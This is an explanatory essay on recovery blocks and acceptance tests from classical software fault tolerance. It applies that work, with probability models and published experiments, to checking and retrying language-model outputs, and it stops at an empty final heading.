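# Recovery blocks and acceptance tests for checking language-model outputs

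## What is a recovery block?

A recovery block is a program structure that lets software continue after one of its routines goes wrong. The program saves its state, runs a routine and applies a check, called the acceptance test, to the result. If the result passes, the program uses it. If the result fails, the program restores the saved state and runs a different routine written for the same job. Computer scientists at Newcastle upon Tyne and their collaborators developed the scheme in the 1970s for ordinary programs. Software built on language models now often works in much the same way. It calls a model, checks the output and, if the check fails, calls the model again or calls a different one.

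Horning, Lauer and colleagues (1974), in *A program structure for error detection and recovery*, described a way of structuring programs to help designers build and validate the parts that detect software errors and recover from them. They also described a mechanism that saved restart information automatically, and they believed the extra running time and storage it needed were tolerable. A year later Brian Randell, one of the four co-authors, published *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1975, reprinted 1978), which Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, credit with introducing recovery blocks. Randell's 1975 paper addressed errors caused by design mistakes remaining in the software, as well as occasional hardware breakdowns.

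Engineers already dealt with hardware failures by keeping a spare and switching to it when the original broke down. This works because parts wear out one at a time. Software does not wear out, and a copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the original. If a sorting routine mishandles an empty list, a second copy mishandles it in the same way, so the spare has to be a different program.

Everyday speech mixes up the words failure, error and fault. *Reliability Issues in Computing System Design* (Randell, Lee and Treleaven, 1978) defines a failure as the event in which a system's behaviour departs from its specification. An error is an item of incorrect information in the system's state, and a fault is the cause of an error, such as a broken component or a bug. For example, if a programmer types "less than" where a billing program needs "less than or equal to", the mistake in the code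 is a fault, the wrong balance that the program then stores is an error, and sending the customer a wrong bill is a failure. An acceptance test is meant to catch the error before it becomes a failure. The system can then keep working without anyone finding the fault, which stays in the code.

Design faults are harder to contain than component failures. *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report for NASA, observes that the effects of a component failure usually stay close to the component, and that engineers may even be able to list them in advance. A design fault may disrupt a part of the system that seems unconnected to it. Melliar-Smith thought it safest to assume that the affected part could do anything, including produce "plausible but subtly misleading results".

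### How the block runs

Each routine that may produce the result is an alternate, and the one that the program tries first is the primary alternate. Simcox (1988), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, a memorandum written for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, gives the procedure in six steps:

1. Save the state of the system. This saved state is the recovery point.
2. Run the primary alternate.
3. Apply the acceptance test to its result.
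4. If the result passes, discard the recovery point and leave the block. The program has now committed itself to the result.
5. If the result fails and another alternate remains, restore the saved state, run that alternate and go back to step 3.
6. If no alternate remains, report failure. This is the error exit.

Melliar-Smith writes it in a notation that puts the test at the top, although it runs last:

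```
ensure   acceptance test
by       primary alternate
else by  second alternate
else by  third alternate
else error
```

If an alternate fails to deliver a result, for example because it divides by zero or overruns a time limit, the block restores the state and starts the next alternate, as it would after a failed acceptance test. Recovery blocks can be nested, and Melliar-Smith counts a crash in the acceptance test itself as a failure of the surrounding block.

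The same acceptance test checks the result of every alternate. The designer writes it using only variables that the surrounding program can see, and it has to establish that the surrounding program can continue with the result. The alternates therefore need not produce the same result. In one of Melliar-Smith's examples, the program must add an item to a sequence, but the test checks only that the sequence is consistent afterwards. The first two alternates add the item by different methods. The next leaves the item out and issues a warning, and the last returns an empty sequence with a stronger warning. Simcox gives a more practical example, a radar tracker whose primary alternate is a full Kalman filter (an elaborate statistical estimate of where the aircraft is), followed by a simpler filter and then plain dead reckoning. Melliar-Smith and Simcox also suggest keeping the previous release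 of a program as the alternate to the new one.

To restore the state, the system must have saved it. Copying everything on entry to each block would be far too slow, so the mechanism Melliar-Smith describes saves the old value of a variable belonging to the surrounding program just before an alternate first changes it. The acceptance test can also use these saved values to compare a variable's current value with its value before the alternate ran.

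The only trace of a failed attempt is a log entry for engineers to read later. The next alternate starts with no information about what its predecessor did or why the test rejected it. Melliar-Smith regarded this as a strength because restoration deletes all the effects of the faulty routine, so the block does not need to diagnose the fault.

The main alternative to the recovery block, N-version programming, runs several independently written versions of a program on the same input and takes a vote among their outputs. A recovery block runs its alternates one after another and never compares their outputs. Avižienis, a pioneer of the voting approach, points out that somebody therefore has to write a separate acceptance test for every service, whereas voting can use one generic procedure for finding a consensus.

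### A sort that passes its test and is wrong

Melliar-Smith's best-known illustration sorts a list of numbers, S:

```
ensure   sorted(S) and sum(S) = sum(prior S)
by       quickersort(S)
else by  quicksort(S)
else by  bubblesort(S)
else error
```

The three alternates are sorting methods, the last of which is slow and simple. The test checks that the numbers are in order and that they add up to the same total as before the sort ("prior S" is the list as it was on entry). A complete test would also check that the output contains exactly the items of the input, each the same number of times. Melliar-Smith used the sum instead because the complete check takes more work.

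Suppose the block receives the list [3, 1, 2], and a bug makes the primary alternate return [2, 2, 2] instead of [1, 2, 3]. The output counts as sorted because no number is smaller than the one before it, and its sum is 6, the same as the input's. It therefore passes the acceptance test, and the block discards the recovery point without running the other two sorts, which might well have returned the right answer.

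How much this gap matters depends on the bugs. An easy mistake in a sorting routine is to overwrite one item with a copy of its neighbour, which might turn [1, 2, 3] into [1, 1, 3]. The test catches this because the sum drops to 5. Changing any single number always changes the sum, so a wrong list can pass only if two or more changes cancel out. But the test is useless against a routine that replaces every item with the average of the list, which is one way to get [2, 2, 2], because the output is always in order and (rounding aside) always has the right sum.

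The probability that a test passes a wrong result is its miss rate, written *b* here:

*b* = P(test passes | result is wrong)

Melliar-Smith uses the letter *g* for the same quantity. The probability is taken over the wrong results that the alternates actually produce, so the miss rate depends on both the test and the routines it checks. For example, the sum test has a miss rate of zero for the overwriting routine and one for the averaging routine. An acceptance test is therefore weak if it has a high miss rate for the errors that occur in use, even if it looks strict.

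A test can also go wrong in the other direction. The false rejection rate, *a*, is the probability that it fails a correct result:

*a* = P(test fails | result is correct)

The sorting example can produce this mistake too. Computers round when they add decimal fractions, so the order of the additions can affect the last digit. In the usual double-precision arithmetic, [0.3, 0.2, 0.1] added from left to right gives 0.6, while the correctly sorted list [0.1, 0.2, 0.3] gives 0.6000000000000001. The test requires the sums to be equal, so it rejects the correct list. The block then restores the state and runs quicksort, and does the same with bubblesort. Both return the same correct list, and the test rejects it each time, so the block takes the error exit even though all three routines work. Allowing a small difference between the sums would prevent this but would let some slightly wrong lists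 through, so *a* would go down and *b* would go up.

An acceptance test's wrong rejections are easier to discover than its wrong acceptances. Every rejection is logged, so an engineer can look into it and see that the result was correct. When a wrong result passes, there is no log entry to investigate, and the first sign of the error may be a failure elsewhere in the system. Melliar-Smith concedes that this kind of inadequacy is harder to locate.

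An acceptance test was originally meant to check that a result is acceptable, without having to establish that it is fully correct. Melliar-Smith leaves the degree of rigour to the designer, but says the test should ideally cover every part of the specification that the calling program depends on. Simcox reports that by 1988 people were considering tests of correctness instead, because the scheme's reliability depends so heavily on the test.

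### A model call as a recovery block

Consider a program that asks a language model to write a function, runs unit tests on the code and asks again if one of them fails. Its parts line up with those of the sort:

| Part | In the sort | In the model call |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery point | The list on entry | The files and the conversation before the call |
| Primary alternate | Quickersort | The first call to the model |
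| Acceptance test | In order, with the same sum | Unit tests, a format check or a model judge |
| Commitment | The program uses the sorted list | Later steps use the code |
| Other alternates | Quicksort, bubblesort | Another call to the same model, or a call to a different one |
| Error exit | "error" | The program stops, or hands the task to a person |

A model judge is a language model asked to decide whether an output is acceptable. Its decisions matter most in an agent pipeline, a sequence of model calls and tool actions, because later steps use the results of earlier ones, including any mistakes the judge accepted.

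Some recent work on agents handles failure much as a recovery block does. *HerAgent* (2026) presents a system that installs the software a code project needs before a coding agent can work on it. The system divides the installation into blocks, validates each one and saves a checkpoint after it. When a block fails, the system returns to the last validated checkpoint and tries repairs until one passes or the budget runs out. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) starts from 12 fixed points at which an agent had failed and compares three actions, labelled "retry", "verify" and "replace_agent". The experiment used three models and ran every combination of starting point, action and model eight times, for a total of 864 episodes. In recovery-block terms, "retry" and "replace_agent" are two different choices for the next alternate.

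Language-model systems differ from the classical recovery block in some details that matter. Running the same faulty sort twice on the same list was pointless in 1975, but calling the same model twice may be useful, since a model usually picks its words partly at random and can give a different answer the second time. Whether the second call counts as a proper alternate is a separate question. Many retry loops also give the model the failed attempt and its error message, which the classical block would erase. *HerAgent* relies on the error log to guide its repairs. For example, a clash between two version numbers directs the system to the step that installs packages. If no repair works, the system can attribute the failure to an earlier block, even one that passed its own validation, and return to the checkpoint before it. This allows for errors that the earlier test missed.

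The recovery point also needs more care, because the latest saved state may be the wrong one to return to. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that a snapshot of an agent can be consistent, meaning the computation can resume from it, and still contain a document that failed validation or a plan whose assumptions are out of date.

Melliar-Smith would have been wary of using recovery blocks to check language models. His definition of a system deliberately excluded anything "intelligent", meaning able to determine its own goals and algorithms, because he thought nobody understood such systems well enough to discuss their reliability. But a recovery block can be used without knowing how its alternates work or why one gave a wrong answer. This is convenient when an alternate is a language model, because its errors may not be traceable to a line of code.

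### What the scheme takes for granted

Melliar-Smith compared testing, mathematical proof and fault tolerance as ways to make software reliable by listing the assumptions each one requires. The list for recovery blocks has four assumptions.

Recovery blocks, like testing and proof, assume that the specification is correct. This is the only assumption all three share. If the specification is wrong, the programmers build the mistake into every alternate and the acceptance test enforces it. With a language model, the specification is often just the prompt and whatever its writer had in mind but did not write down.

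The acceptance test has to recognise errors, so its miss rate has to be low. Melliar-Smith singled out this requirement, reporting that in many system failures, earlier test cases had already triggered the fault but the people running them had not recognised the resulting error. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) counts a failure of the acceptance test as a failure of the entire strategy.

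A recovery block depends on being able to restore the earlier state. This is a solved engineering problem for variables in a computer's memory, but agents also send emails and spend money, which restoring memory does not undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a security analysis of five agent frameworks that identified five ways checkpoint and rollback can fail and demonstrated failures that included a double payment. For example, an agent could pay an invoice and then fail a later check. If the framework restores a state in which the invoice is unpaid, the agent may pay it again. Some systems attach a compensating action to each step, such as a refund for a payment, but this helps only where such an action exists and succeeds. The idea is old, and Melliar-Smith deliberately left it out of his scheme, which relies on automatic reversal alone. How often restoration works for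 current agents is largely unknown, because researchers describe rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well they perform, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory.

Finally, the alternates have to be independent of one another and of the test. This assumption worried Melliar-Smith most. If a programmer believes that "sorted" means largest first, they will write both the routine and the test to use that order, and the block will accept the wrong list without trying the second alternate. Similarly, a language model that misreads a request can write incorrect code and unit tests that the code passes.

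## What did engineers find when they wrote acceptance tests?

A recovery block depends on its acceptance test, but in the scheme's first decade engineers had little guidance on how to write one. Slivinski, Broglio and colleagues (1984), in *Study of Fault-Tolerant Software Technology*, surveyed the field for NASA and found no general method for designing acceptance tests or for analysing how well they work. Engineers did at least have a list of the kinds of check to consider. Hecht (1979), in *Fault-Tolerant Software*, distinguished four:

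- Requirement checks compare the result directly with what the program is supposed to achieve. Squaring a computed square root, for example, should give back the original number.
- Accounting checks compare totals. If a bank moves money between its customers' accounts, the sum of all the balances should stay the same.
- Reasonableness checks reject values that are impossible or very unlikely, such as an aircraft speed that doubles within a tenth of a second.
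- Checks built into the computer catch events such as a division by zero or an attempt to write to protected memory.

The test in the sorting example combines a requirement check (the numbers are in order) with an accounting check (the sum is unchanged). Reasonableness checks take little effort and suit almost any program that produces numbers, but they pass every wrong answer that looks plausible. A requirement check can be nearly complete when the answer is easy to verify, as with a square root. For many programs, though, the only obvious way to verify the answer is to compute it again, which means writing a second program with its own bugs. Simcox advised keeping acceptance tests short, simple and smaller than the routines they check, and acknowledged that suitable tests are hard to devise.

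The easiest test to write is a time limit, which catches late answers but not wrong ones. In the "deadline mechanism" that Slivinski and colleagues describe, a timer replaces the acceptance test. If the primary alternate is going to miss its deadline, a simpler alternate with a known running time supplies the result.

Telephone engineers had already shown that simple checks could find a lot of errors. The Bell System's TSPS, a switching system for telephone lines, kept redundant information in its data structures, and an audit program periodically checked them for consistency. According to Slivinski and colleagues, each installation averaged between 10 and 100 corrections a day even after several years of operation, while automatic restarts happened only about once every two months. TSPS repaired damaged data in place, without returning to a saved state, and could tolerate losing some of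 it. These figures count only the errors the audits caught, so the miss rate can't be calculated from them.

### A naval command system

Researchers at Newcastle began a more realistic trial of recovery blocks in 1981. Anderson, Barrett and colleagues built a naval command and control system with recovery blocks and ran it through simulated battles. In *Software Fault Tolerance: An Evaluation* (1985), they concluded that the approach could significantly improve the reliability of critical real-time systems.

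According to Simcox, the software had about 8,000 lines and received simulated radar, sonar and navigation data. An operator watched a radar display and used it to direct helicopter attacks on a hostile submarine. The system ran 14 activities concurrently, which makes recovery harder. If one activity has already passed a wrong value to another, restoring only the first leaves the second with bad data. Restoring the second may mean restoring a third, and so on, possibly back to the start of the program. To prevent this, the designers grouped activities that exchanged data and gave each group a shared recovery point. They also used a specially designed hardware cache to save and restore the state quickly.

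The experiment had three phases of 60 runs each. Whenever the system detected an error, the researchers tried to identify the fault behind it. Their main measure was failure coverage, the number of successful recoveries divided by the number of potential failures.

| Phase | Conditions | Failure coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First trial of the recovery mechanism | 0.68 |
| 2 | Same command software, corrected recovery mechanism | 0.53 |
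| 3 | Further improvements to the recovery mechanism, and some alternates from inexperienced programmers | 0.81 |

The average is about 67%, so roughly a third of the potential failures still happened. To avert a failure, a test had to detect the error, the recovery mechanism had to restore the state, and another alternate had to produce a result that passed, so this figure does not give the miss rate of the acceptance tests alone. The recovery mechanism was a prototype and caused some of the failures itself, but leaving those out raises the average only to 72%. By a rough calculation, about four-fifths of the unsuccessful recoveries had some other cause, such as an error that no test detected or a second alternate that also failed.

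The differences between the phases are hard to explain. Coverage fell in the second phase even though the recovery mechanism had improved and the command software was the same. The researchers could not repeat a run exactly, so the fall may reflect which faults the operators happened to trigger. Coverage was highest in the third phase, when inexperienced programmers had written some of the alternates. This may be because beginners make cruder mistakes, which are easier for a test to catch. But the recovery mechanism had also improved again, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

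The system ran for an average of 0.74 hours between failures with recovery blocks and 0.31 hours without them, so it ran about 2.4 times as long before failing. This ratio is more informative than the times themselves, which are short partly because the researchers ran the simulation in fast mode through quiet periods.

The acceptance tests and alternates behind this improvement added an estimated 60% to the application software. The researchers also measured system overheads of 33% in code, 35% in memory and 40% in running time. Early figures from the project, which Slivinski and colleagues obtained from Anderson, had put the recovery mechanism's performance loss at only 10%. According to Simcox, another team's design for part of London's air traffic control software grew by about 40% with recovery blocks. These overheads depend heavily on how many alternates a designer includes and how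 long the tests are.

### Checks from 24 programmers

The Newcastle experiment measured the whole scheme at once, so it could not show how good the acceptance tests were on their own. Leveson, Cha and colleagues studied the checks separately in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990). They took eight programs from an experiment that Knight and Leveson had published in 1986 and assigned three programmers to each, 24 in all. All eight programs read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a possible threat.

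Each programmer first wrote checks using only the specification. They then read the program they had been given, noted any faults they spotted, and added checks based on the code. Simcox reports that they had a week. Some of their checks recalculated a value by a different method or worked backwards from the outputs to the inputs. Others tested whether a value was in range or whether the program used its data structures correctly.

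The programmers wrote more than 800 checks, of which only 34 were effective. Just 4 of those 34 came from the specification alone.

The apparent success rate of about 4% is misleading because most of the checks were on parts of the programs that had no faults to detect. The eight programs had only 20 known faults between them, and the programmers found 12. Even that count overstates how well the checks worked, because programmers found six of the 12 by reading the code. Three people also worked on each program, so one person writing an acceptance test alone would probably have found fewer faults.

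Simcox, who described the experiment two years before the 1990 paper, gives somewhat different figures. He reports that the programmers detected just over half of 26 known faults. Checks based on the specification found about 20% of the detected faults, code reading found 40%, and checks based on the code found 40%. He also notes that individuals differed greatly in their ability to write effective checks. A team that gives the job to one engineer could therefore do much better or much worse than average.

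Leveson and colleagues found three reasons why checks failed to detect errors:

- The programmer chose the wrong strategy. For example, a range check cannot detect a distance that is wrong but still within the permitted range.
- The programmer put the check in the wrong place. A good check is no use if the program skips it on the inputs that trigger the fault.
- The check reused the faulty code. If a program calculates an angle incorrectly and the check calls the same routine to calculate it again, the two answers will agree.

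Some checks also raised false alarms, and adding checks introduced new faults into the programs. In a recovery block, a false alarm could replace a correct result with a wrong one from another alternate. The programmers made mistakes in their checks even though Slivinski and colleagues had expected acceptance tests to go wrong rarely, because a test is supposed to be simpler than the routine it checks.

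One programmer ignored simplicity and rewrote the whole program as his check. It caught only 13 of 80 failures, a miss rate of about 84%. In the other 67, both programs failed identically, so comparing them revealed nothing. A second program is in one sense the most thorough check possible, since it covers everything the first does, but it still misses failures when both programs give the same wrong answer.

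The checks in the experiment also revealed six previously unknown faults, even though researchers had already compared the outputs of 28 versions of the program on a million random inputs. Comparing outputs can only reveal errors that reach the output, while a check inside a program can also examine intermediate values and may find one that is wrong even when the final answer is right.

Slivinski and colleagues describe a similar case in a Canadian nuclear power plant, where a shutdown system used two separately written programs. A rounding error in one program showed up in operation, and that program detected it before the other did.

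An ordinary acceptance test might have missed these six faults because it can read only the surrounding program's variables, not an alternate's intermediate values. To test those values, engineers would have to put checks inside each alternate as well as at the end of the block.

### Checks on a large collection of programs

In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) used a much larger sample than eight programs for the same job. His programs came from the Online Judge, a website that sets programming problems and automatically marks the solutions people send in. By May 2004 it had received more than 2.5 million programs for about 1,500 problems, most of them probably from university students. For most of the problems he analysed, van der Meulen ran the programs on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs and recorded where each one failed. This let him measure how much a run-time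 check (one that operates while the program runs) would help.

One of the problems he used, "3n+1", involves sequences that start with a whole number. Each even number is halved, and each odd number is tripled and increased by one, until the sequence reaches 1. Starting from 3 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, which has eight numbers. The program receives two numbers and has to find the length of the longest sequence that starts from either of them or any whole number between them. For 1 and 9 the answer is 20, the length of the sequence that starts from 9.

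The order of the two inputs should make no difference, so one possible check is to swap them, run the program again and compare the answers. Suppose a programmer forgets that the first number might be larger. Given 9 and 1, the program searches an empty range and returns 0, but it returns 20 when the inputs are swapped, so the check catches the error. Another program might put the inputs in the right order but stop one number too early, searching only from 1 to 8. It would return 17 both times, and the check would accept the wrong answer. A programmer choosing this check in advance would not know which mistake the program would contain.

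Van der Meulen found that run-time checks reduced the probability of failure, but much less, and far less consistently, than running a second program and comparing the answers. He concluded that it is "fairly random" whether a check matches the faults that programmers make. When the programs were reliable, a second program reduced the probability of an undetected failure by about a hundredfold on average.

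Van der Meulen's figure is an average, which can be high even if some pairs of programs share a serious fault. It is therefore compatible with the result for the rewritten program, which missed 67 of 80 failures. An engineer who builds one system gets only one pair, and that pair may share such a fault.

Other designers had already tried to make recovery blocks less dependent on the acceptance test. Slivinski and colleagues describe the "consensus recovery block", which runs every version of the program before testing anything. If two or more outputs agree, the system accepts that answer. If they all disagree, it applies an acceptance test, starting with the output of the version the designers consider best. This avoids many of the errors that a weak test would let through, but it assumes that the versions have no faults in common. In the 67 cases where the original and rewritten programs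 failed identically, the system would have accepted the wrong answer without running the test.

Van der Meulen also found that run-time checks did negligible harm to the programs, whereas Leveson and colleagues had reported false alarms and new faults. The difference may be partly due to size. Online Judge programs are shorter than those in the 1990 experiment, which leaves less room for a badly placed check or a mistake in the check itself.

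### Routines that often go wrong

The programs in the 1990 experiment gave correct answers on more than 99.9% of inputs, so the results are a poor guide to how many errors a test would catch in a less reliable routine. According to Slivinski and colleagues, Knight planned to require each program to pass 200 random tests before entering his original experiment. A fault that affects one input in a hundred has a 13% chance of getting through 200 such tests (0.99²⁰⁰), while one that affects one input in a thousand has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰). The programmers who wrote the checks were therefore looking for faults that earlier testing had missed.

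The low success rate in 1990 does not show that acceptance tests would be ineffective for language models, because a model that gets one task in ten wrong may make many errors that are much easier to catch. For example, it might leave out a required field or write code that does not run, and a simple test could detect either.

Frequent errors are not necessarily easy to catch. If they were, run-time checks should have worked better on the less reliable programs in the Online Judge collection, but Van der Meulen found them equally effective on reliable and unreliable programs. In conventional software, programmers often remove checks at the end of development because they think the program is now correct, but he concluded that the checks would still be useful.

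How much an acceptance test helps depends on how often the routine fails. Suppose a test misses half of all wrong results. If a routine gives one wrong result in every 1,000 runs, the test catches an error about once every 2,000 runs, which may not be worth the extra work. If a routine gives 200 wrong results in 1,000 runs, the same test catches about 100 of them. This is a much larger benefit, but the other 100 still get through, so the second routine with the test is far less reliable than the first without it.

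Some of the problems that Leveson and colleagues found do not depend on how often a routine fails. For example, a test that shares the routine's mistake will tend to miss the resulting errors. Writing checks from the specification alone may also be a particular problem for people who use language models. In the 1990 experiment, 30 of the 34 effective checks came from programmers who had the code. Someone writing a test for a model's output cannot read the model's reasoning from its parameters the way a programmer reads source code, but they can collect examples of its wrong answers and write tests for recurring mistakes.

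## How far can retries help when the test is weak?

Suppose a program asks a language model for an answer and asks again whenever an acceptance test rejects it. Each attempt is correct with probability *p*. The test rejects a correct answer with probability *a* (its false rejection rate) and accepts a wrong one with probability *b* (its miss rate). Assume for now that all tasks are equally hard and that attempts are independent, so a rejection does not change the odds for the next attempt.

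An attempt produces a correct answer that passes with probability *p*(1 − *a*), and a wrong answer that passes with probability (1 − *p*)*b*. The probability that the test accepts an attempt, *A*, is the sum of the two:

*A* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

The program takes the error exit only if the test rejects all *N* attempts:

P(error exit) = (1 − *A*)ᴺ

Otherwise it accepts an answer, and the chance that this answer is correct is

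P(correct | accepted) = *p*(1 − *a*) / *A*

The last formula does not depend on the number of attempts. A second attempt happens only after a rejection, and an answer that passes on the second attempt is exactly as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. Retries let the system return an answer more often, but they do not make the accepted answers more accurate.

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and the test has *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.2. Each attempt has a 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 chance of producing a correct answer that passes and a 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 chance of producing a wrong one that passes, so *A* is 0.5. If the program may try three times, it takes the error exit on 12.5% of tasks (0.5³). The other 87.5% end in an accepted answer, and 76% of those answers (0.38/0.5) are correct.

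| Attempts allowed | Correct answer | Wrong answer accepted | Error exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 12% | 50% |
| 2 | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| 3 | 66.5% | 21% | 12.5% |
| No limit | 76% | 24% | 0% |

The 76% limit depends much more on the miss rate, *b*, than on the false rejection rate. Halving *b* to 0.1 would raise the limit to 86%, while eliminating false rejections would raise it only to 77%.

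In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the same formula for a system that generates all *N* answers first and then picks one at random from those that pass. Stopping at the first answer that passes gives the same chance of success and avoids the remaining attempts. In Iyengar's simulations, based on measured success rates for competitive programming problems, stopping early in this way used 5–25% less of the budget.

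### More reliable but less safe

The table shows two kinds of failure, which differ in how much harm they do. Arlat, Kanoun and Laprie (1990), in *Dependability Modeling and Evaluation of Software Fault-Tolerant Systems*, called a failure benign if the system detected it and delivered no result, and catastrophic if the system delivered a wrong result without noticing. They used "reliability" for the absence of any failure and "safety" for the absence of catastrophic ones. An error exit therefore reduces reliability but not safety.

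In the example, going from one attempt to three raises the chance of avoiding any failure from 38% to 66.5%. But the chance of avoiding an undetected failure drops from 88% to 79%, so the retries make the system more reliable but less safe. Even with three attempts, the system is much safer than a program with no test, which would use a wrong answer 60% of the time.

Arlat and colleagues modelled a recovery block with two alternates and one acceptance test. If both alternates share a fault that the test does not, the test rejects both results and the block exits with an error. A wrong result gets through only if an alternate and the test have a related fault, such as a shared misreading of the specification. In N-version programming, faults that the versions share are a serious danger to safety, because agreement counts as evidence of correctness in the vote.

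Their reliability model has no separate miss rate. They assumed that the test misses an error only when it has a related fault, so they would attribute the whole 12% in the example to faults shared by the language model and the test. They also concluded that a recovery block is more reliable than a single program only if the acceptance test is more reliable than the alternates. That is easy to achieve when the alternates fail six times in ten, but hard when they fail once in a thousand runs.

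Melliar-Smith's analysis of the block assumed that alternates rarely fail. He found that, to a first approximation, the number of alternates doesn't affect the probability of an undetected error once there are at least two. If the primary alternate is right 99.9% of the time, the block hardly ever runs the next one, so there are few chances for the test to miss a wrong result from it. With a model that is right 40% of the time, second and third attempts are routine, and they raise the rate of undetected errors from 12% to 21%. Melliar-Smith also doubted that a test that checks only whether a result is acceptable could have a low enough miss rate for very high reliability.

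### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Real tasks vary in difficulty. Iyengar reports that one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved 128 mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The figure calculated from the measured success rates is only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

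This changes the effect of retries. Suppose that half of the tasks are easy, with *p* = 0.95, and half are hard, with *p* = 0.05. The test is the same as before. On the first attempt:

- An easy task ends with a correct answer accepted 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), a wrong answer accepted 1% of the time (0.05 × 0.2) and a rejection 8.75% of the time.
- A hard task ends with a correct answer accepted 4.75% of the time (0.05 × 0.95), a wrong answer accepted 19% of the time (0.95 × 0.2) and a rejection 76.25% of the time.

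Averaged over the two kinds of task, the test accepts a correct answer on 47.5% of tasks and a wrong one on 10%, so 83% of the accepted answers are correct. The remaining 42.5% of tasks go on to a second attempt. About nine-tenths of these are hard, because the test rejected far more attempts at hard tasks. Repeating the calculation for these tasks gives the second row of the table, and repeating it again gives the third.

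| Attempt | Tasks still open | Hard tasks among them | Correct answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 47.5% | 10.0% | 83% |
| 2 | 42.5% | 90% | 5.8% | 7.3% | 44% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 99% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 24% |

Percentages are of all tasks, except in the second and last columns of figures. The second attempt produces more wrong answers than correct ones, although neither the model nor the test has changed. An engineer who looked only at the total might miss this, because 71% of the answers accepted over the three attempts are correct.

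Treating these tasks as a single group with an average *p* of 0.5 would overestimate the share of correct answers with unlimited retries, giving 83% instead of the true 59%. The worst tasks are those the model cannot do at all, where *p* is zero. Every accepted answer is then wrong, and a test with a 20% miss rate has an 89% chance of accepting one within ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

### When to stop

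Whether another attempt is worth making depends on what each outcome costs. Let a correct answer be worth *V*, and let a silent error (a wrong answer that the test accepts) cost *S*. An error exit costs *E*, perhaps because a person has to take over the task, and each attempt costs *C*. After a rejection, the program can take the error exit or try once more. Write *c* for the probability that the next attempt produces a correct answer that passes, and *w* for the probability that it produces a wrong answer that passes. The attempt is worth making if

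*c*(*V* + *E*) − *w*(*S* − *E*) > *C*

A correct answer brings in *V* and also avoids the cost of the error exit. A wrong answer avoids that cost too, but incurs *S*. When a silent error costs more than an error exit and attempts are almost free, the rule becomes simpler:

P(next accepted answer is correct) > (*S* − *E*) / (*S* + *V*)

Suppose that a correct answer is worth $10, a silent error costs $10, an error exit costs $5 and an attempt costs 50 cents. With the easy and hard tasks above, a second attempt has *c* = 0.136 and *w* = 0.171. Its expected benefit is about $1.18, which is more than the 50 cents it costs, so it is worth making. A third attempt loses about 6 cents even before paying for the model call. If a silent error cost $20, the program should stop after one attempt, because a second attempt would be worthwhile only if its accepted answers were correct more than half the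 time, and they are correct 44% of the time.

A retry limit makes sense here because each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. If all tasks were equally hard, *c* and *w* would be the same for every attempt. An attempt worth making once would then be worth making again, and only a shortage of time or money would be a reason to stop after three rejections.

The rule also explains why retries can look better on a benchmark than they are in use. A benchmark that counts only correct answers scores silent errors and error exits as zero. With *S* and *E* both zero, another attempt is worthwhile under the formula whenever the expected gain covers the cost of the call, no matter how many wrong answers the test accepts.

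### Early experiments with language models

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how large the gap can be between producing a correct answer and identifying it. The researchers generated up to 10,000 answers to each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 answers to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried selecting a final answer by majority vote, by the scores of a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) and by a combination of the two. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly.

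These methods compare a finished collection of answers, whereas a recovery block tests each answer separately and stops at the first that passes. Brown and colleagues also studied tasks that come with tests. On a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. But they used the same tests to select solutions and to grade them, so the 56% includes any wrong solutions that the tests missed.

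In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the ordinary unit tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, as the acceptance test. They then checked the accepted programs with much larger sets of tests that other researchers had written for the same tasks. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because GPT-4o's first answers were correct more often than their accepted ones. Similarly, in the example at the start of this section, a stronger model that is right 80% of the time would beat the retry loop's 76% limit without any test.

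They also measured how many attempts are worthwhile when wrong answers are penalized. They generated 200 programs per HumanEval task, shuffled their order 1,000 times and recorded the first program to pass within each limit on attempts. A correct program earned 1 point and an error exit earned nothing, while the penalty for a wrong program was varied from 0 to 8 points. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

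Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a model like the one above, in which tasks are either easy or hard. They set it to match Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, with 58% of tasks easy (*p* = 0.87) and the rest hard (*p* = 0.13). The test missed 25% of wrong answers and rejected no correct ones. Under these conditions, 84% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are correct, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. If a silent error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the program should therefore stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the program should stop after one.

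Some models, including the Code Llama family, were exceptions. Their proportion of wrong answers rose much more slowly with further attempts, so more retries were worthwhile when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Many of the wrong answers that passed came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so the average miss rate was too high for some tasks and too low for others.

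### What has changed since 2024

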